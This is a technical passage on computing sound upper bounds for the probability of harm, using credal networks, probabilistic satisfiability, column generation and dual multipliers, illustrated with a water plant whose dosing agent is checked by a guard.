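When probabilities are known only within limits, "independent" can mean at least two things. *Strong independence* requires every extreme point of the credal set (a member that isn't a mixture of other members) to satisfy the ordinary definition of independence. The *strong extension* of a network is the largest credal set that fits the network in this sense. Strong independence suits a component with one fixed failure rate that engineers don't know exactly.

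*Epistemic irrelevance* is weaker. One variable is epistemically irrelevant to another if learning the value of the first leaves the credal set for the second unchanged. The second variable's probability distribution may still depend on the first, as long as it stays in that set. *Independent Natural Extension for Infinite Spaces* (De Bock, 2018) defines epistemic independence as irrelevance in both directions.

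*On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which strong and epistemic independence lead to different upper probabilities. Restated in terms of valves, each of two valves is open with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5, and harm occurs if exactly one is open. The upper probability of harm is 1/2 under strong independence and 6/11 (about 0.545) under epistemic independence. The worst case under epistemic independence gives probability 2/11 to both valves being open and 3/11 to each of the other three combinations. The first valve is then open with probability 0.4 if the second is open and 0.5 if it is shut, and the same holds with the valves exchanged. Both probabilities are within the limits, but because they differ, the valves are not independent in the ordinary sense.

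Strong independence implies epistemic irrelevance, so a bound computed under irrelevance is sound under both assumptions. It also has a practical advantage, because for yes-or-no variables the constraints are linear. At the plant, irrelevance of F to G given C means that the limit of 0.4 still holds when the agent orders an overdose:

P(F and G and C) ≤ 0.4·P(F and C).

A similar inequality with 0.02 applies without a disturbance. The ordinary linear program then gives

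P(H) ≤ 0.4·P(F and C) + 0.02·P(F and not-C) ≤ 0.04·P(C) + 0.0002·(1 − P(C)) ≤ 0.00418.

This bound is the same as the one under strong independence, and it comes with a certificate. Instead of assuming independence, the engineers therefore only need evidence that the guard's limits hold when the agent orders an overdose. They can test this by injecting overdose orders with and without a disturbance.

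Irrelevance can loosen the bounds more when the question includes an observation. In another example from Mauá and colleagues, a reading depends on a hidden state, and the question is about another variable linked to that state. The upper probability of one value of that variable is 3/7 (0.43) under strong independence and 15/28 (0.54) under irrelevance, because irrelevance lets the reading's error rate vary with the variable in question. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) presents irrelevance as a practical alternative because it makes some inferences tractable, but notes that the bounds may be too conservative to use.

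### Combining local bounds step by step

The plant's bound can be computed in two small steps. The engineers first find the highest probability of harm in each state of C, which is 0.04 with a disturbance and 0.0002 without. They then treat these two numbers as a gamble on C and find its upper expectation. This rule, the *marginal extension*, can be written for any gamble f and earlier variable X as

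upper E(f) = upper E( upper E(f given X) ).

The rule extends to longer sequences of variables, and each step needs only a small optimisation. It is exact if each local distribution can be chosen separately for every history of earlier variables. Strong independence can prevent this. For the valves with limits of 0.4 and 0.5, the rule lets the second valve be open with probability 0.4 if the first is open and 0.5 if it is shut. This gives an upper probability of 0.55, compared with 0.5 under strong independence. Epistemic independence gives 0.545, which is slightly lower than the rule's value because it also requires the second valve to be irrelevant to the first.

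Mauá and colleagues prove that strong independence and epistemic irrelevance give the same bounds in one important case: a chain of hidden states, each of which produces a reading, where the query is about the latest state given the readings so far. Their proof works backwards through the chain, one local optimisation at a time. A monitor that must judge whether an agent is malfunctioning now, from the alarms so far, has this structure. The bounds can differ if the query is about an earlier state given later readings.

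### Solving the multilinear program

If the local limits don't constrain one another, a multilinear function reaches its highest value when every local distribution is an extreme point of its own credal set. The most direct method is to try every combination of extreme points. The plant has five intervals and so 32 combinations, but a network with 80 intervals has about 10²⁴. *Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (2013) reduces the work by using the separation between local sets. Under epistemic independence, listing extreme points is even less practical, but a linear program doesn't need the list. A chain of four yes-or-no variables can have more than six million extreme points, according to Cozman and colleagues' overview.

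Another approach is to optimise the products directly. Cozman, de Campos and colleagues (2012), in *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assessments*, first shorten the problem by introducing unknowns for intermediate results. In a chain of five variables with three values each, the probability of one final value is a sum of 81 products of up to five factors. Adding the probabilities of the intermediate variables as unknowns reduces this to 30 products of two factors.

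The engineers then replace each product with a new unknown and add linear inequalities that the product must satisfy. For example, let w = f1·g1, where f1 ≤ 0.1 and g1 ≤ 0.4. Since (0.1 − f1)·g1 can't be negative, w ≤ 0.1·g1, and for a similar reason w ≤ 0.4·f1. The resulting linear program is a *sound relaxation*, which means it allows every solution the original problem allowed and usually more, so its maximum is never below the original maximum. To tighten the bound, the solver splits the range of one unknown in two and solves a linear program for each half. The higher of the two results is also a sound bound, so the engineers can stop at any time. They can also keep a certificate for each piece.

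Experiments in 2004 tested this method on networks with the structure of Alarm, a 37-node model for medical diagnosis. On average, it located the upper probability to within 1.1 percentage points with yes-or-no variables and 2.6 with three-valued variables, but it could not solve a few of the three-valued networks within an hour. A faster method that passes intervals between neighbouring nodes left gaps of 5.6 and 22 points, respectively. It refines a method from *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (2012).

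### A faster relaxation

Wijk and colleagues relax the problem in a different way. They compile the network into a circuit of sums and products and maximise each sum separately, from the inputs to the output. The same local probability can appear at several places in the circuit, and they let it take a different value at each, so the result is never below the true maximum.

Their example is a disease with a severe strain that infects at most 10 percent of patients. A severe case tests positive with probability 0.5 and has symptoms with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. A decision rule gives treatment only if the test and the symptoms agree. The test and symptoms disagree in half of all severe cases, whatever the probability of symptoms, so the upper probability of an untreated severe case is 0.05. But if the circuit takes the test first, the relaxation allows a symptom probability of 0.4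 after a positive test and 0.8 after a negative one, and the bound rises to 0.07. If the circuit takes the symptoms first, the same symptom probability must apply to both test results, and the bound is exactly 0.05.

Wijk and colleagues prove that their bound is exact for a modified network in which each local probability must stay within its limits but may depend on every earlier variable in the chosen order. The step-by-step rule allows this same dependence. Different orders allow different dependences, so trying several orders can lower the bound.

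They tested the method on *CREPO* (2021), a public collection of small and medium-sized credal networks. For 768 queries an exact answer was available:

| Method | Mean error | Mean time, including compilation | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact elimination | 0 | 626 ms | None |
| ApproxLP | −0.0523 | 384 ms | Never too high |
| Relaxation, one order | +0.0018 | 8 ms | Never too low |
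| Relaxation, 30 orders | +0.0015 | 827 ms | Never too low |

ApproxLP, a popular method, alternates between linear programs and ordinary Bayesian network calculations. Any error it makes is an underestimate, and its error averages five percentage points, so it can't be used to guarantee an upper bound on the probability of harm.

On another 192 queries, exact elimination ran out of memory at 16 GB, and only the relaxation gave a guaranteed bound. The relaxation handled a 70-node network in about five minutes, nearly all of it spent on compilation, while ApproxLP and the exact method ran out of memory. After compilation, the running time is proportional to the circuit's size, but some networks need enormous circuits.

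### How hard exact answers are

The difficulty depends on both the shape of the network and the meaning of independence. Mauá and colleagues summarise the known results:

| Network | Strong independence | Epistemic irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of hidden states, question about the latest | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Tree (at most one parent per node, no loops) | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Several parents allowed, no loops | NP-hard | NP-hard |
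| Loops allowed | NP^PP-hard | NP^PP-hard |

"Polynomial" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and "loops" are cycles in the graph when the direction of the arrows is ignored. NP^PP is believed to be a harder class than NP. Roughly, the solver has to search a huge number of candidate worst cases, and evaluating each one requires a full Bayesian network calculation, which is already hard.

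Failure models have a useful exception. If all variables are yes-or-no and the network has no loops, the 2U algorithm finds exact bounds under strong independence in polynomial time. With three-valued variables, the problem is hard even on trees. Mauá and colleagues also cite an approximation scheme that reaches any chosen accuracy in polynomial time if the network is close to a tree and each variable has a limited number of values.

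### Logical credal networks

Credal networks require evidence as one set of limits for each row of each table. Real evidence may also include an overall failure rate, or a limit on a combination such as "F or G". *Logical credal networks* accept upper and lower limits on the probability of any logical formula, conditional or not, and derive independence assumptions from a graph of the formulas. This makes them close to natural extension with an added Markov condition.

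The extra freedom matters even in tiny models. In *Approximate Inference in Logical Credal Networks*, Marinescu, Qian and colleagues consider an event a with probability 0.2 to 0.3. Another event b has probability 0.6 to 0.7 given a, 0.1 to 0.2 given not-a, and 0.3 to 0.4 overall. The correct range for b is 0.3 to 0.35, which can be computed with an ordinary linear program because the example assumes no independence. The paper reports that 2U, which isn't designed to handle the overall limit on b, returns 0.1 to 0.26, so its upper figure is too low.

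The standard exact method has one unknown per atom and one product equation per independence condition. On random loop-free networks, its average time rose from 0.4 seconds with five propositions to 71 minutes with ten. On random directed acyclic networks with ten propositions, it took nearly five hours. The solver, ipopt, searches for a local optimum, and the method does not prove that no better one exists.

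Marinescu and colleagues' approximate method, ARIEL, passes intervals back and forth between propositions and the formulas that contain them, and solves a small non-linear program at each formula. It took four to six seconds for networks with ten propositions and about 25 hours for one with 100,000. Its answers were practically exact on the loop-free networks, as a theorem predicts. On the other random networks with ten propositions, its upper probabilities were off by 0.06 to 0.09 on average. That error is many times the plant's harm bound, and ARIEL doesn't guarantee that its upper probabilities are at least as high as the exact ones.

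Later work has the same trade-off. Marinescu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Logical Credal Networks*, look for the most probable explanation of an observation. They state that their approximate methods guarantee neither upper nor lower bounds. Their exact searches solved some problems with eight propositions within two hours but none with ten, while the fastest approximate method handled problems with 70 in about two minutes. One application checks a language model's answer against retrieved passages that may contradict one another. On artificial test cases, exact evaluation handled answers with two factual claims, and the fastest approximation handled answers with 100. *Branch and Bound Search for Exact MAP Inference in Credal Networks* (Marinescu, Cozman and colleagues, 2026) returns to exact methods for the same type of question in ordinary credal networks.

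For harm bounds, the more promising results concern the structure of the problem. *Markov Conditions and Factorization in Logical Credal Networks* (2023) shows that logical credal networks without directed cycles factorise in the usual way. *Dealing with cycles in graph-based probabilistic models* (Cozman, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) obtains a factorisation for a class of graphs that allows some cycles, and shows that it leads to multilinear programs. Existing sound relaxations of such programs could give logical credal networks the one-sided guarantee that ARIEL lacks.

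## Solving programs with too many outcomes to list

A linear program that lists every atom is practical only for small models, because n yes-or-no propositions can produce 2ⁿ atoms. The water plant's model has two propositions and four atoms. If the engineers added 38 propositions for sensors, valves, alarms and software states, it could have 1.1 trillion atoms, and storing one number for each would take 8.8 terabytes. They could still compute the upper probability of harm by starting with a few atoms and using a solver to find others as needed. But if the solver stops too soon, its answer is too low, so the engineers also need a way to get a sound bound from an unfinished calculation.

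### How hard the problem is

Merging atoms shrinks some large models. Hansen and colleagues point out that m assessed events yield at most 2ᵐ atoms, however many propositions the model contains. Ten assessed events and the harm event therefore yield at most 2¹¹ = 2,048 atoms, even with 100 propositions. Merging doesn't help when the model also has hundreds of assessments.

Computer scientists call the consistency check *probabilistic satisfiability*. Given some logical formulas and their probabilities, the task is to decide whether any probability distribution matches them all. Ordinary satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values makes every formula in a set true, is the special case in which every probability is 1, so probabilistic satisfiability is at least as hard. It is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard but a proposed solution is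 quick to check. Finger and De Bona note in *A Logic Based Algorithm for Solving Probabilistic Satisfiability* that it remains NP-complete even for some kinds of formula that make ordinary satisfiability easy.

Bounding the probability of harm is also a consistency problem. The upper probability of harm is at least 0.01 exactly when the assessments remain consistent after the engineers add the constraint P(H) ≥ 0.01. These problems don't include independence assumptions, which can make them even harder, as they do in credal networks.

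### Why a worst case needs few atoms

Although a model can have trillions of atoms, some worst-case distribution gives positive probability to at most k + 1 of them, where k is the number of assessments. As with moments, if a distribution uses more atoms than that, probability can be shifted among them until one is empty, without violating an assessment or lowering the probability of harm. Finger and De Bona credit the result to Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, who published it in 1988.

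The limit can be tightened slightly by counting only the constraints that hold with equality. At the plant, these are the limit on P(F), the conditional limit and the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. A worst case therefore needs only three atoms: "F and G", "F only" and "neither". Adding propositions doesn't change this number. A model with 140 propositions and 300 assessments can have about 10⁴² atoms, but some worst case uses at most 301 of them.

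This also explains why a consistent set of assessments has a short proof of consistency. The proof is a list of at most k + 1 atoms with their probabilities, which anyone can check quickly, although finding the list is hard.

### Column generation

Each atom is a column in the table of numbers that defines the linear program, so the standard method for finding the right atoms is called *column generation*. It works as follows:

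1. Choose a few atoms on which at least one distribution satisfies all the assessments.
2. Solve the *restricted master program*, which is the primal program with only these atoms. The solver returns a probability of harm, a multiplier λi for each assessment i, and the constant a.
3. Solve the *pricing problem*: among all the atoms of the model, find the one with the largest *reduced cost*, h(j) − a − Σi λi·gi(j).
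4. If the largest reduced cost is 0, stop. Otherwise, add that atom to the master program and return to step 2.

The reduced cost is the amount by which atom j violates its dual constraint. When it is 0 or less for every atom, the multipliers satisfy all the dual constraints, and the master program's answer is the upper probability of harm. A positive reduced cost means the multipliers don't yet account for the harm in that atom, so adding the atom to the master program might raise the answer.

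For the plant, the engineers can start with the atoms "neither" and "F only". The harm doesn't occur in either atom, so the restricted master program returns 0, with a and all three multipliers equal to 0. The reduced cost of each atom is then h(j), which is 1 for "F and G" and 0 for the others, so the solver adds "F and G".

With three atoms, the master program returns 0.006, with a = 0 and multipliers of 0.3, 0 and 1. Treating F and G as variables that are 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise, the reduced cost is now

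F·G − 0.3·F − (F·G − 0.3·F) = 0.

All the terms cancel, so no atom can improve the answer, and the procedure ends without using "G only". The cancellation does not depend on any other proposition, so it would prove the same bound of 0.006 in the model with 1.1 trillion atoms, without anyone having to list them.

In a more complicated model, the engineers may not know any suitable starting atoms. They can find some by running column generation on a preliminary program, which lets a distribution violate the assessments and minimises the total violation. If the minimum is above 0, the assessments contradict one another. Hansen and colleagues suggest keeping up to about five times as many atoms in the master program as there are assessments.

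### Stopping early

Stopping after the plant's first master program would have made the harm appear impossible. A restricted master program covers only some of the distributions in the credal set, so its maximum is never above the upper probability of harm and is usually below it. The grid of dosing errors understated that probability for the same reason.

The multipliers make it possible to correct this. Let v be the answer of the restricted master program, which equals a + Σi λi·bi by strong duality. Let r be the largest reduced cost over all the atoms of the model, including those missing from the master program. Raising a by r satisfies every dual constraint, just as in the repair of a solver's rounded multipliers, so

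P(H) ≤ a + r + Σi λi·bi = v + r.

The upper probability of harm therefore lies between v and v + r. For the plant, the upper bound v + r is 0 + 1 = 1 after the first master program and 0.006 + 0 = 0.006 after the second.

Unfortunately, the sound bound may not improve until the very end. The three protection channels show this. They fail with probabilities of at most 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and harm requires at least two failures. One possible run is:

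| Atom added | Master program's answer | Multipliers on the three channels | Missing atom with the largest reduced cost | Sound bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failures (start) | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | All three fail | 1 |
| All three fail | 0.01 | 1, 0, 0 | Only 2 and 3 fail | 1 |
| Only 2 and 3 fail | 0.02 | 0, 1, 0 | Only 1 and 3 fail | 1 |
| Only 1 and 3 fail | 0.03 | 0, 0, 1 | Only 1 and 2 fail | 1 |
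| Only 1 and 2 fail | 0.03 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | None | 0.03 |

In each of the first four rows, the multipliers leave one harmful atom entirely uncovered, so its reduced cost is 1 and v + r is 1 or slightly more, which is a vacuous bound on a probability. By the fourth row, the master program has reached the correct answer of 0.03, but its multipliers don't prove that this answer is correct.

The engineers should therefore keep the lowest sound bound, whatever its source. Bounding each pair of channels by its less probable member gives 0.04, as before, and corresponds to multipliers of 2, 1 and 0. The engineers have this bound before the first round, and the run produces no lower one until the last row.

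For very rare harms, the solver has to continue until r is much smaller than the upper probability itself.

### Solving the pricing problem

Column generation moves the difficulty into the pricing problem, where the solver must search all the atoms without listing them. Hansen and colleagues do this by writing logical formulas as arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "A and B" becomes A·B, "A or B" becomes A + B − A·B, and "not A" becomes 1 − A. The reduced cost is then an algebraic expression in the propositions, and the solver looks for the assignment of 0s and 1s to them that maximises it.

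One way to make the program linear is to replace each product A·B with a new variable w and require w ≥ 0, w ≤ A, w ≤ B and w ≥ A + B − 1. If A and B are each 0 or 1, these inequalities force w to equal A·B. The result is an integer linear program, which many commercial and free solvers accept. Hansen and colleagues consider this approach efficient.

In early rounds, any atom with a positive reduced cost will do, and a quick heuristic search can usually find one. But the heuristic can fail even when such an atom exists, so Hansen and colleagues run an exact algorithm at least once. In their experience, this last step is not too slow, because most multipliers are 0 by then and the expression has few terms left.

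The engineers can get a sound bound without solving the pricing problem exactly, because they only need a number that is certain to be at least r. An integer programming solver that runs out of time reports the best atom it has found and a ceiling that no atom's reduced cost can exceed. Suppose the master program's answer is 0.006, the best atom found has a reduced cost of 0.0001, and the ceiling is 0.002. The sound bound is then 0.006 + 0.002 = 0.008. Adding the best atom's reduced cost instead would give 0.0061, which could be too low. A heuristic provides no ceiling, so its result cannot support a guarantee.

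An outside reviewer checking the multipliers for a large model faces the same problem and also needs a proof of the ceiling. SCIP's certificates can provide that proof because they cover integer programs.

### What solvers have achieved

The published experiments are mostly old. In 1991, *Column Generation Methods for Probabilistic Logic* reported solving problems with up to 140 propositions and 300 clauses (statements such as "A or B or not C"). In their 1999 survey, Hansen and colleagues describe early experiments with 200 logical sentences, 20 of them conditional, which took about 30 minutes on a workstation of the time. Later experiments handled up to 500 unconditional sentences. The method also solved problems that included comparisons between unknown probabilities, taking about 1,000 seconds for 100 propositions, 200 sentences and 200 comparisons.

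Programs for ordinary satisfiability, known as SAT solvers, became much faster after 2000. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Finger and De Bona, 2011) used one to solve the pricing problem. This works because a linear inequality whose variables are all 0 or 1 can be written as a logical formula. For example, 2A − B + C ≥ 2 holds exactly when A is true and either B is false or C is true. The condition that a new atom must improve the master program is such an inequality, so the SAT solver can search for an atom that satisfies both it and the model's logical rules.

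One of their examples concerns three friends who go to the same bar. At least two of them are there every night, yet each says he goes on only 60 percent of nights. The solver starts by ignoring the rule about two friends, so it can have all three go on 60 percent of nights and nobody on the rest. It then tries to replace the forbidden atoms, such as "nobody goes", with permitted ones, but it can't remove them completely. The three claims imply an average of 1.8 friends per night, while the rule requires at least 2. At least 10 percent of nights would have to break the rule, so the claims can't all be true.

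Older methods gave each certain rule its own row in the master program, as an assessment with probability 1. Finger and De Bona made the important change of moving these rules to the pricing problem, so the master program has rows only for the uncertain assessments. They also tested the older approach and attributed its long running times mainly to the extra rows. Moving a rule to the pricing problem has the same effect as deleting the atoms it forbids, so it is just as unsafe if the rule may be false.

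With this method, a consistent problem with 400 propositions, 400 clauses and 50 uncertain assessments took 0.76 seconds. An inconsistent one with 200 propositions, 800 clauses and 100 uncertain assessments took 29.4 seconds. Finger and De Bona also tried translating the whole problem into one large satisfiability problem, but that became almost impractical with only six uncertain assessments. SAT solvers and computers have improved since 2011, so problems of these sizes can now be solved at least this quickly.

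Both of their methods decide only whether assessments are consistent, but the engineers can use them to bound the probability of a harm H by bisection. The engineers add the assessment P(H) ≥ c for some number c. If the solver proves that the assessments are now inconsistent, every distribution in the original credal set gives H a probability below c.

The experiments also showed a *phase transition*, an abrupt change from problems that nearly always have a solution to problems that nearly never do. In random problems with three propositions in each clause, the change depends on the number of clauses per proposition. A solver quickly finds a solution when there are few clauses and a contradiction when there are many. The slow cases cluster around the point where about half the problems have a solution. For ordinary satisfiability, that point is at about 4.3 clauses per proposition. In the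 experiments with 150 propositions and 12 uncertain assessments, it was at about 3.9.

The size of a model is therefore a poor guide to how long a solver will take, and adding rules can make a problem easier. But the exact figure of 3.9 is of little use for a water plant, because the rules engineers write have a structure that random clauses lack, so engineers should test a solver on their own model.

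### Splitting the model into groups

Many large models consist of parts that interact only through a few shared propositions. The engineers can then use a small set of atoms for each part, instead of one huge set for the whole model, and require the probabilities of whatever neighbouring parts share to match.

Suppose a model has 31 propositions in 15 groups of three, and each group shares one proposition with the next. If every assessment and the harm event involve only propositions from a single group, the decomposed program has 15 × 8 = 120 unknowns and 14 equations that require each shared proposition to have the same probability in both of its groups. The ordinary program could have more than two billion unknowns.

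The two programs give the same bounds if the groups form a chain or a tree, because distributions that agree on their shared propositions then always fit into one joint distribution. If the groups form a loop, each group's distribution may agree with its neighbours' even though no joint distribution fits them all, as happened with the three test campaigns for the protection channels. The decomposed program still allows such combinations, so its upper bound on the probability of harm is sound but may be higher than necessary.

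*Probabilistic Satisfiability and Decomposition* shows that van der Gaag's decomposed model gives the same bounds as the ordinary one. The paper concludes that ordinary probabilistic satisfiability already takes some independence relations into account. In the example, the small distributions can always be combined so that the groups are independent given the propositions that link them, so evidence for this independence would not lower the bound. Independence can lower the bound only when the harm or an assessment connects different groups, as when a power disturbance affects both the agent and the guard and the harm requires both to fail.

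Decomposition can also be combined with column generation, which then has a separate pricing problem for each group. The paper reports that this combination has several advantages over column generation on the undivided model, mainly because most of the numbers in the decomposed program are zeros that a solver can skip.

### Local rules

An approach that takes less computation is to apply simple rules, such as Fréchet's inequalities, to a few events at a time. A computer program can apply these rules repeatedly until none of them narrows any interval further. The amount of computation depends on the number of events and rules, not on the number of atoms.

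The resulting bounds are sound, since each rule is valid for every distribution, but they may be loose. At the plant, a single rule, multiplying 0.02 by 0.3, gives the exact answer. For the protection channels, local rules give 0.04 instead of 0.03 because they handle each pair of channels separately and don't account for the same failures appearing in several pairs.

*Merging the Local and Global Approaches to Probabilistic Satisfiability* (2004) combines local rules with linear programming. The local results supply good initial multipliers, and *stabilised* column generation discourages the multipliers from moving far from them in a single round. This prevents jumps like those in the run for the protection channels, where the whole weight moved from one channel to the next. The linear program then confirms that the local bounds are the best possible or finds better ones. The local rules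 also provide a step-by-step justification of the final bound, which most people will find easier to follow than a list of multipliers.

### Simplex or interior-point methods

When the atoms fit in memory, the engineers can use the simplex method or an interior-point method, which moves through the inside of the feasible region. Walley suggested Karmarkar's method, an early interior-point method, for large problems, but newer ones have since replaced it. Nakharutai compared the simplex method with two interior-point methods, affine scaling and primal-dual, for checking whether assessments avoid sure loss. After improvements such as a direct way to calculate starting points, both interior-point methods were faster than the simplex method in most tests, and Nakharutai concluded that the simplex method is not a good choice for this check.

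That conclusion doesn't hold for column generation. Each master program differs from the previous one by a single atom, so the simplex method can continue from the corner it last reached, while interior-point methods usually have to restart much further from the optimum. The simplex method also returns distributions with few atoms. In a large model, though, the pricing problem may take most of the time, in which case the choice of method for the master program matters little.

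### What the AI-produced results of 2026 change

In October and November 2026, AI systems settled three famous questions about how hard these problems are. The results concern worst cases, and none of them makes large harm bounds noticeably easier to compute.

On 24 November, OpenAI published a *strongly polynomial* algorithm for linear programming. As Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, mathematicians have had algorithms since Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method whose running time is at most polynomial in the number of unknowns, constraints and digits in the data. In those algorithms, longer numbers slow each arithmetic operation and can also increase the number of operations. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the limit on the number of operations doesn't depend on the number of digits. Whether such an algorithm exists was the ninth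 problem on the mathematician Stephen Smale's list. The problem was still open in February 2026, when Natura's *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* described a possible route to a solution.

For a model whose atoms the engineers can list, the new algorithm needs no more operations in the worst case for a limit such as 0.0200000001 than for a limit of 0.02. But the worst-case number of operations still depends on the size of the written program. With n propositions, that program can have 2ⁿ columns, which is more than a trillion when n is 40. A number of steps that is polynomial in 2ⁿ is exponential in n, so probabilistic satisfiability remains NP-complete and the pricing problem is as hard as before.

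OpenAI's disproof of the *polynomial Hirsch conjecture* came out on the same day. The conjecture said that any two corners of the feasible region can be connected by a path along its edges, in a number of steps polynomial in the number of constraints and unknowns. Kalai, who led a public collaboration on the problem in 2010, discusses the disproof in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026). Some regions have corners much further apart than the conjecture allowed, so no existing or future version of the simplex method that moves only along edges between exact corners can be fast in every case.

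Engineers have no reason to stop using the simplex method. Mathematicians have known since 1972 that it can take exponentially many steps, but according to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way To Optimize*, it has always been fast in practice. In 2001, Spielman and Teng showed that a little randomness in the data removes the exponential cases, and in 2025 Bach and Huiberts greatly improved the guaranteed running time. Huiberts says that the smallest region in OpenAI's construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, and that real solvers don't visit only exact corners. They often change the limits slightly during the calculation, for example, and simplex methods that do this have a proven polynomial running time. These changes can slightly affect the answer, which is another reason to check the final multipliers against the original assessments.

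The third result concerns satisfiability, and so the pricing problem. The *exponential time hypothesis* said that any algorithm for 3-SAT, the version with three propositions per clause, needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case for some constant c above 0. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic released its own soon afterwards. A month later, Mazor and Pass had an elementary proof of 18 pages, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm works for any fixed number of propositions per clause, and its running time is a polynomial factor times

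2^(O(n·log log n / √(log n))).

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. The algorithm doesn't give faster methods for all NP problems. For example, it gives no faster method for Subset Sum, which asks whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The pricing problem also contains a weighted sum, with the multipliers as weights. If the multipliers have many digits, translating this sum into clauses could also add enough variables to cancel the speedup.

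The algorithm offers no practical gain. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's parameters that the algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 propositions and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version of it will beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique behind the fast SAT solvers. These solvers learn a new rule from each dead end, which lets them skip combinations that would fail for the same reason.

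## Finding which assessments, stated or left out, set the bound

Once the engineers at the water plant have an upper probability of harm of 0.006, they will want to know which of their three limits it depends on and what further evidence would lower it. They can learn much of this from the multipliers, though these are easy to misread. They also have to check the model for omissions. Leaving out evidence can only make the bound higher than necessary, but if the model omits a possible outcome, the bound may be too low.

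### Multipliers as rates of change

A limit's multiplier is the rate at which the bound changes as that limit changes. The limit P(F) ≤ 0.02 has a multiplier of 0.3, so raising it to 0.03 raises the bound by 0.3 × 0.01, from 0.006 to 0.009. The limit on P(G) has a multiplier of 0, so raising it does not change the bound.

These rates hold only within a range. The bound is 0.3 times the limit on P(F) until that limit reaches 1/6, then stays at 0.05 because harm requires a guard failure. Hansen and colleagues prove that with unconditional assessments the upper bound is a concave, piecewise linear function of the limits, so the rate never increases as a limit rises. This also holds for the plant's two unconditional limits while the conditional one stays fixed. A prediction from the multipliers may therefore overestimate the bound but never underestimates it, so the engineers can report it as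 a valid upper bound without solving the program again.

For the conditional limit of 0.3, the multiplier of 1 applies to the constraint P(F and G) − 0.3·P(F) ≤ 0, not to the figure 0.3. Raising that figure by δ loosens the constraint by δ·P(F), and P(F) is 0.02 in every worst case, so the bound rises by 1 × 0.02 × δ = 0.02δ. A conditional limit of 0.4 therefore gives a bound of 0.008. Predictions can also be too low when a conditional limit changes. If the limit on P(F) rises to 0.03 and the conditional limit to 0.4, the bound is 0.012, but adding the two predicted increases to the original bound gives only 0.011.

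A cruder check is to delete each assessment in turn and solve again:

| Assessment | Multiplier | Bound if the limit rises by 0.01 | Bound without the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(F) ≤ 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.05 |
| P(G) ≤ 0.05 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| P(G given F) ≤ 0.3 | 1 | 0.0062 | 0.02 |

If a reviewer rejects the agent's test record altogether, for instance, the engineers can still defend 0.05.

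### Duplicates and ties

Suppose two teams test the agent separately and each justifies P(F) ≤ 0.02. Deleting either limit alone leaves the bound at 0.006, so each looks unnecessary, but deleting both raises the bound to 0.05. A solver may assign the whole multiplier of 0.3 to one team's limit or divide it between the two, and how it does so has no significance.

One assessment can also back up another without duplicating it. The limit on P(G) seems to have no effect on the bound, but if the limit on P(F) turns out to be worthless, the limit on P(G) keeps the bound at 0.05 instead of 0.3. Engineers should therefore delete assessments in groups as well as one at a time. It makes sense to group assessments that rely on the same test campaign, supplier or expert, since they are likely to be wrong together.

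Another trap is that a program can have several optimal sets of multipliers, which may give different results when an assessment changes. The three protection channels fail with probabilities of at most 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and harm, which requires two failures, has an upper probability of 0.03. Multipliers of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2 prove this bound, as do 1, 1 and 0. If engineers improve channel 3 so that its limit falls to 0.02, the equal multipliers give the correct new bound of 0.025, while the other set still gives 0.03. If channel 3 deteriorates instead and its limit rises to 0.04, the equal multipliers give 0.035, but the bound stays at 0.03, the value given by the other set.

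For small changes, the bound rises at the rate of the smallest optimal multiplier and falls at the rate of the largest:

| Channel | Limit | Range of optimal multipliers | Bound if the limit rises by 0.01 | Bound if the limit falls by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1/2 to 1 | 0.035 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 1/2 to 1 | 0.035 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0 to 1/2 | 0.03 | 0.025 |

Channel 3 is the least reliable, yet improving it helps half as much as improving either of the others.

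A solver returns only one optimal set of multipliers. To find the range of one assessment's multiplier, the engineers can hold the dual value at its optimum and minimise, then maximise, that multiplier. In a small model, it is easier to raise and lower the assessment's limit, solving again each time.

### How essential each premise is

Adams and Levine gave this rule about the smallest and largest multipliers in their 1975 paper *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*. They were studying how uncertain the conclusion of a valid argument can be, given the uncertainties of its premises, where a statement's uncertainty is the probability that it is false. Hansen and colleagues list them among those who arrived at Hailperin's linear program.

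In the channel example, the premises are that each channel works, and the conclusion is that at least two do. Adams and Levine call a set of premises *essential* if the conclusion doesn't follow from the remaining ones. No single premise is essential, but every pair is. The smallest essential sets correspond to what fault-tree analysis calls minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the harm.

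The sizes of these sets give a sound bound without optimisation. An essential set is minimal if removing any member stops it being essential. Each premise gets the weight 1/c, where c is the size of the smallest minimal essential set that contains it, or 0 if none does. Whenever the conclusion is false, all the premises in at least one minimal essential set are false. If that set has s members, each has a weight of at least 1/s, so their weights add up to at least 1. The conclusion's uncertainty is therefore at most the weighted sum of the premises' uncertainties. For the channels, every weight is 1/2 and the bound is 0.03, which is exact.

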